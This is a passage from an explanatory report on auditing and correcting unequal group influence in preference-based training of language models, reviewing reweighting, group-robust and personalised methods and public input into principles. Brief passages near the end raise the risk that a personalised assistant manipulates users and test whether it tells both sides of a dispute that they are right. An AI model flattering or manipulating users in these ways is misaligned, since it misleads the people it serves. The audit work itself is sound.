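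The model gives the better-known village twice the weight, whichever village that is, and village A's weight is a further 20% higher for unrelated reasons. If A's weight had been 2.4 times the other village's in both versions, familiarity would have had no effect.

The auditor can put the statements into the prompt or train the model further on them. Prompting takes less compute, but training is closer to how a model learns about real populations, and the two might give different results. With either method, the auditor can rewrite A's statements to sound warmer or harsher and measure the effect of tone on the same scale. The auditor can also run the test before and after safety training to see whether the training increases, removes or reverses the favouritism.

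## Correcting uneven influence

A group can have too little influence because few of its members gave feedback, because developers pooled its members' comparisons with those of people who disagree, or because the model gives the group's interests less weight. A remedy for one of these problems may not fix another, so the auditor should identify the cause before anyone chooses a remedy.

| Fault | Remedy | Main cost |
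|---|---|---|
| B has varied raters, but A made more comparisons | Reweight the comparisons | Noisier scores |
| Too few people from B gave feedback | Recruit more of them | Money and time |
| No answer on offer expressed B's view | Sample more varied answers | A model still writes them |
| The system guesses B's wishes from A's | Ask B more, or add local information to prompts | Someone has to survey B |
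| One group fares much worse than the rest | Train for the worst-served group | A lower average |
| The groups want incompatible answers | Separate or personalised reward models | Private data, and more agreement with users |
| All raters share an irrelevant bias | Estimate the bias and remove it | Someone must decide what is irrelevant |
| A few employees wrote the principles | Ask the public | Contested principles tend to drop out |

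The sign estimator, which reduces pooling's discount on firm preferences, is missing from the table because it doesn't correct unequal numbers of comparisons.

### Recruiting and reweighting

Suppose groups A and B should have equal weight, but 900 of 1,000 comparisons come from A and 100 from B. A developer can multiply the training penalty by 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for each of A's comparisons and by 0.5/0.1 = 5 for each of B's. Each group then has half the total weight. In the earlier pooling example, this reduces the choice answer's lead in the reward model's scores from 0.78 to 0.

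The price is precision, because half the result now rests on 100 comparisons. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 1,000² / (900 × 0.56² + 100 × 5²) ≈ 360.

The weighted data give scores about as precise as 360 equally weighted comparisons would. When two groups have equal total weight, the formula for this equivalent number simplifies to 4 × (A's comparisons) × (B's comparisons) / (all comparisons), which can also be used to calculate how much precision new recruits would add.

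| Comparisons from A | Comparisons from B | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 360 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 364 |
| 900 | 200 | 655 |
| 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Another 100 comparisons from group B add about 80 times as much as another 100 from group A, so recruiting in group B is worth the effort even when its members are much harder to reach.

Reweighting can't add views that B's raters never expressed. If those raters are all women in their thirties, multiplying their comparisons by 5 adds no information about what their mothers prefer. Reweighting also increases the influence of individual raters. If one enthusiast made 70 of B's 100 comparisons, she now has 35% of the total weight, so the developer should cap how much any one person can contribute. If the developer kept only majority labels, B's outvoted choices are lost, and there may be nothing to reweight.

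A balanced reward model can also leave an imbalance from pretraining in place. When it scores two answers equally, tuning keeps them at the base model's odds, which were 80 to 20 in the earlier example. The developer would also have to change the example answers, perhaps by including some that present both options.

Reweighting doesn't always make the service worse for the majority. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested it on two sets of simulated users, each with a 15% minority who had rare preferences. In one set, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 72.7% for the minority and fell from 78.4% to 76.4% for the majority. In the other, it rose for both groups. But the largest weight they tried was 1.3, which raises a 15% share only to about 19%, so the experiment gives little evidence about the effect of a weight of 5.

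### Training for the worst-served group

Weighting groups by size has no effect when the groups are the same size but one is harder to learn. Some methods therefore measure how well the model performs for each group during training and focus on the group it serves worst.

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) first measured the harm from uneven representation. They had GPT-4 play raters from two groups and trained one reward model on the pooled choices. With equal numbers of raters, the model correctly predicted 70% of the second group's choices. When the first group had ten times as many raters, accuracy fell to 42% for the second group and rose from 67% to 72% for the first. Chance accuracy is 50%, so more often than not the model gave a higher score to the answer that the minority had rejected.

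Their remedy works as follows.

1. Choose a number of groups and start a reward model for each.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts her choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on its own raters' comparisons. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.
4. Have the language model write answers, and score them with every reward model.
5. Find the group with the lowest average score and adjust the language model to raise it, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.
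6. Repeat steps 4 and 5, because another group may now have the lowest score.

The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. The second figure in each cell is for the group that becomes a minority in the last column.

| Test | MaxMin | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair of groups | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
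| Second pair | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| Third pair | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

The gap between the first and last columns overstates what the method achieves. MaxMin learned its two reward models from an even mix of 60 simulated users, so the fair comparison is with the middle column. By that comparison, the second group gains 2 to 8 points, and with only 50 test prompts, chance could produce most of that gain. The experiment shows convincingly that pooling hurts a small group, but not that the method could find and protect one in uneven data.

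In a smaller experiment, 80% of the simulated raters wanted cheerful film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. The ordinary method produced cheerful, long-winded reviews, and MaxMin produced cheerful, short ones. MaxMin could satisfy both groups because a review can be cheerful and short, but an answer can't both urge the daughter to take her mother in and treat a care home as equally good.

Another weakness of step 5 is that its choice of the worst-served group may depend on an arbitrary constant. Adding 10 to every score in B's reward model changes none of its predictions but makes B look better off than A. A developer can reduce the problem by setting each group's average score for the starting model to zero and comparing gains from there. This still assumes that one point means the same to both groups, so it doesn't solve the old problem of comparing different people's well-being.

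Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid the arbitrary constant by comparing prediction errors instead of scores. Their method needs no separate reward model, but it requires knowing which group each rater belongs to.

1. Give each group a starting weight.
2. Draw a comparison at random from the pooled data and calculate the language model's penalty for it.
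3. Multiply the weight of that rater's group by e^(η × penalty / the group's share of the data), where η sets the speed of adjustment.
4. Rescale the weights to add up to 1.
5. Train the model on that comparison, in proportion to the group's weight divided by its share of the data.
6. Repeat with a new comparison.

Dividing by the group's share makes up for how rarely a small group comes up in step 2. Suppose A and B start with equal weights, A's average penalty is 0.5 and B's is 0.9. With η = 0.01, B's weight reaches about 60% after 100 rounds and keeps rising until the model serves B as well as A.

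But B's penalty may never fall that far. If B's members split 65 to 35 on a typical pair, even a perfect model has an average penalty of 0.65 for B. For a group that splits 80 to 20, the minimum is 0.50. The method would keep adding weight to B even after the model had nothing left to learn about it. Subtracting each group's minimum from its penalty would fix this, with the minimum estimated from repeated comparisons of the same pairs.

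Ramesh and colleagues tested the method with a small Gemma model on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. Training put extra weight on the second and fifth groups, which are Egypt and Japan if the numbering follows the order in which the researchers list the countries. Japan had the most data of the five, so a correction that favored smaller groups would have reduced its weight. The researchers attribute the difficulty with the two groups to the base model, which already did worse on them before preference tuning.

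The training data treated each country's most popular answer as the right one, so this method kept one country's views from overriding another's but did not protect minority views within a country. The prompts also named the group, so the model learned to give Egyptians and Japanese different answers rather than to find one answer for both. A product that used this method would have to know or guess each user's group.

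Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method helps little when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn, and that it can lower average performance. They offer a setting that trades average performance against protection of the worst-served group. That setting should depend on the weighting rule the auditor chose, since full protection of the worst-served group matches only one of the rules available to her.

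### Separate reward models

If groups A and B want opposite answers, no single score can satisfy both. Developers can instead train a reward model for each group, though they then have to decide which model to use for whom.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) is weak evidence for this, although its results seem to support it directly. The paper reports that separate reward models cut the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points, and it attributes the original gap to a majority dominating the pooled data. But the 60 raters were simulated, in three groups of 20 that preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. The group it calls the majority was no larger than the others, so its size can't explain why the pooled model served it best.

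The pooled model was also right only 46.9% of the time, which is worse than random guessing, and guessing would have produced no gap between groups. Roughly 80 test comparisons per group are too few to establish a change of 6.3 points. The rise in overall accuracy to 67.9% is more convincing and suggests that one simple model couldn't fit three conflicting tastes, which would be true whatever the sizes of the groups.

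*PAFO* is a better test because its minorities really are small. It trains separate models and then merges them.

1. Train a reward model on everyone, giving it an identifier for each user and a few of her past choices.
2. Make a copy for each minority group and train it further on that group's comparisons alone.
3. Start a new model from one of these copies. For each comparison, train it to match both the rater's choice and the probability predicted by the model for her group.

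The merged model no longer needs group labels, but it still uses the identifier and the past choices. The table gives the percentage of minority and majority choices that each reward model predicted correctly.

| Reward model | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| One score for everyone | 56.7 / 87.9 | 31.5 / 78.8 |
| Personalised (step 1) | 70.3 / 89.3 | 69.7 / 78.4 |
| Personalised and reweighted | 73.3 / 90.1 | 72.7 / 76.4 |
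| Minority model alone (step 2) | 86.7 / 74.5 | 82.7 / 49.4 |
| Merged (step 3) | 75.0 / 91.1 | 74.5 / 78.7 |

Most of the improvement for the minority comes from personalisation. Merging adds about 5 points to the gain from personalisation, but only 1.7 points to the gain from mild reweighting. On the first dataset, which has 15 minority users with 20 test choices each, 1.7 points is five choices out of 300. The minority model used by itself works best for the minority but badly for the majority, which shows how much the groups conflict.

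Every user in these tests was simulated. Some were mixtures of existing reward models, and others always chose one style of GPT-written answer, such as "literature" or "business". Minority users had 20 training examples each, like everyone else, but lacked other people who shared their tastes. The results therefore don't show how the method treats someone who has rated only two answers. It is encouraging for such people, however, that adding one past choice to the prompt improved predictions more than adding a second did.

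### Personalisation for people with little data

Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, change the reinforcement learning step instead of the reward model. In a common version of that step, the language model writes several answers to a prompt, and training rewards those that score above the average of the batch. Wang and colleagues compare each answer with the past scores for the user's preference group:

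credit = (score − the group's past average) / the group's past standard deviation.

An answer that scores 0.4 then counts as a success for a group that averages 0.3 and as a failure for a group that averages 0.8. Because each group's average covers all of training so far, a rare group has a usable baseline even when few of its members appear in a given batch.

The main test used the film histories of about 6,000 real people. A Qwen model had to pick the film a person watched next.

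| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best- and worst-served clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| Same, with averages for each cluster within the batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| Variational preference learning, which infers a hidden profile | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| Averages for each cluster over all of training | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

The new method made the model more accurate but narrowed the gap by only 1.2 points. In another test in the same paper, it led in accuracy by 2 points. Personalisation does not necessarily make a model fairer, since variational preference learning raised the average but nearly doubled the gap.

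For someone with little data, the benefit of clustering depends on whether the system puts her in the right cluster. When Wang and colleagues assigned clusters at random, the advantage of clustering disappeared. Adding clusters helped up to about 20, but with very many, each had too few people. A new user from a small group may therefore get no benefit, or be served according to other people's tastes.

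Asking people directly about their values avoids this dependence on past use. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) used a 57-item questionnaire that measures 19 values, such as tradition, achievement and care for others. An occasional user who fills it in gives the system as complete a profile as someone who chats every day.

For each request, a language model rates the relevance of each value as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies that rating by the user's score for the value, which measures how much she prizes it compared with her own average, and picks the two highest results. Suppose the daughter scores +1.2 on independence, +0.8 on care for family and −0.5 on tradition, and the relevance ratings are 1, 1 and 0.5. The products are 1.2, 0.8 and −0.25, so the system instructs the model to emphasise independence and care for family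 and to play down tradition.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh drew 152 varied profiles from a representative sample of 959 Americans and tested them on invented dilemmas. Another model judged which values each answer expressed, and the researchers correlated the ranking of those values with the ranking in the user's profile.

| What the model received | Correlation with the user's values | Logic, out of 5 |
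|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.13 | 4.0 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 | 4.0 |
| All 19 values | 0.29 | 3.6 |
| The most relevant values | 0.37 | 3.8 |
| The same, plus training for those values | 0.52 | 3.4 |

Human readers noticed a smaller effect. On a six-point scale, they rated the expression of the two chosen values at 4.62 in answers based on the relevant values and 4.44 in answers with no personalisation. They also rated the logic of the most personalised answers higher than the judging model did, at 3.9. The study measured whether answers expressed users' values, but not whether the advice helped them.

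The method worked least well for people who put power, status or achievement first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that such priorities conflict with the model's tendency to be cautious and considerate. The questionnaire collects the same amount of data from everyone, but the model still serves some people better than others. These simulated and automatic measures also need to be compared with real users' opinions, where the evidence is modest. In the two-year follow-up to PRISM, a learned personal profile added only 1.5 points out of 100 to what tuning on everyone's ratings had achieved.

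### Removing a bias that all raters share

Balancing groups won't help when every group makes the same mistake, such as preferring longer answers because they look thorough. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, add a number for each rater's pull towards a feature that the developer names in advance. If only the first answer has the feature,

P(a rater prefers answer 1) = σ(difference in quality + her bias).

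The model learns more from a rater's choice when she picks against her bias than when she picks an answer her bias already favours.

In one test, the researchers planted a bias towards ending answers with names of a certain gender or ethnicity. Ordinary tuning took the model from an even split to using the favoured kind of name 96% of the time, and the new method removed 81 to 95% of that shift. With 227 real raters, the method removed about half of the length that ordinary tuning had added to answers.

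No one can tell from the choices alone whether everyone is biased towards long answers or long answers are better. Someone has to decide how often the feature should appear, and Ferrara and colleagues accept that this is a judgment about values. The method is therefore unsafe for the question about the mother, because a developer who declared "mentions duty" an irrelevant feature would erase the preference that B's raters were there to express.

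### Public input into written principles

Developers who use AI feedback can widen the group of people who write the principles. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals through Polis, an online platform for finding agreement.

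Roughly half the ideas in the public's list also appeared in Anthropic's principles. The public stressed objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more, and its rules more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. Anthropic then trained a model on each list. The two models were similarly capable and helpful, but the public's model showed less bias on a standard test of stereotypes about social groups.

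Polis sorts people into opinion groups by their votes and can score each statement by multiplying the groups' approval rates. A statement then needs support in every group to score well, which protects smaller groups from rules they reject. Suppose one group has 80% of the participants and another has 20%. If 90% of the large group and 20% of the small group approve a statement, it wins 76% of all votes but scores only 0.18. If 60% of each group approve a statement, it wins only 60% of all votes but scores 0.36.

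It also removes the rules that divide people. Participants proposed a rule putting the common good above individual rights and a rule doing the reverse, but neither made the final list. Those rules are close to the ones that would decide between the duty answer and the choice answer. Without them, the choice depends on the leanings of the model that judges the answers, which were the original problem.

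In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank answers to questions on which people's values differ. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and revised some passages where the two conflicted. OpenAI still decided which changes to accept. In Coyne's terms, participants in both projects supplied evidence but had no authority. A sample of 1,000 also includes only about ten people from a community that makes up 1% of the population, too few to show what its members think.

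### Objections and replies

Critics of personalisation worry that it will confirm people's prejudices. Gârbacea takes this risk seriously, along with the risks that a system will hold users to preferences they have outgrown or learn to manipulate them. She relies on the shared limits described earlier to contain all three. Poole and Jahanbakhsh are less confident that manipulation can be contained, because advice that fits people's values is likely to persuade them, and there seems to be no technical way to separate helpful uses of a profile from harmful ones. They want companies to tell users when an answer has been tailored to their values.

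To test the shared limits with the daughter's question, an auditor can swap profiles and check whether the assistant gives the same account of how the move would affect her mother.

Another objection is that group labels are crude and contain private information. The results on value profiles support the charge of crudeness, since knowing a person's age, gender, politics and ethnicity did almost nothing to help the model express her values. Grouping people by their choices works better and spares them questions about ethnicity or religion, but the inferred groups can be just as revealing. Wang and colleagues recommend letting users see their group, change it or opt out. *PAFO* partly addresses the concern by using groups only during training. Audits can use a small panel of volunteers who agree to state their background, instead of labels on every user.

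Protecting small groups also makes training easier to manipulate. Suppose someone creates fake accounts that claim to belong to B and make 100 comparisons. Those comparisons would have 9% of the total weight without reweighting, but 25% if the developer gave B half the weight. Training for the worst-served group is even easier to manipulate. If fake accounts formed their own group and clicked at random, training could not reduce their average penalty below 0.69, so the algorithm would keep moving weight to them.

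This is a reason to protect the correction rather than abandon it, since without it the largest contributors keep their advantage without needing fake accounts. The developer can fix the list of groups before collecting comparisons, check membership, cap the weight of any person or group, and check B's comparisons against those of a fresh sample recruited separately. These checks are most burdensome for the groups that are hardest to reach. A community whose members have good reasons not to register with a technology company may have to take part through an organisation it trusts.

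### Checking again after the correction

The auditor should set the limits for the second audit before the developer makes any changes. That audit should include only people from A and B whose comparisons were not used in the correction.

| Measure to repeat | What would count as failure |
|---|---|
| Each group's share of the weight | More than five points from the target, or one person above the cap |
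| Influence, by reversing B's choices and retraining | B's share of the movement is more than five points from the target |
| Accuracy on pairs where A and B disagree | The reward model still sides with A more often than the yardstick allows |
| Accuracy on pairs where they agree | Accuracy has dropped for either group by more than the agreed cost |
| Open answers to 200 versions of the daughter's message | The balance between duty and choice has not moved towards the target |
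| The test with stated stakes | One person in A still counts for more than one in B, or A keeps a fixed advantage |
| The same dispute told from each side | The assistant tells both parties they are right more often than before |

A smaller accuracy gap between the groups is not enough to show that a correction worked, because a reward model that guessed at random would have no gap. Accuracy on the response pairs where the groups agree reveals this failure. If it falls from 75% to 60%, the correction has made the model worse for everybody.

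On pairs where groups A and B want opposite answers, a single reward model can improve for B only by getting worse for A. If it matched A's preference on 75% of these pairs before and the standard calls for equal weight, a fall to about 50% is the intended result. A personalised model can give each group its own answer, so its accuracy should rise for B without falling for A. The auditor should report its accuracy separately for people with fewer than five past ratings.

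If the reward model passes but the open answers still lean towards A, the cause is probably the example answers, the prompts or the base model. If the reward model and the open answers both pass but the test with stated stakes fails, the model can identify what B wants but still gives it less weight.

The developer should repeat the audit after each major update, because new conversations and ratings can undo a correction that worked at launch. If B's share of influence drops from 50% to 40% over two updates while the original comparisons and weights stay the same, the auditor should look for the cause in the newer data.
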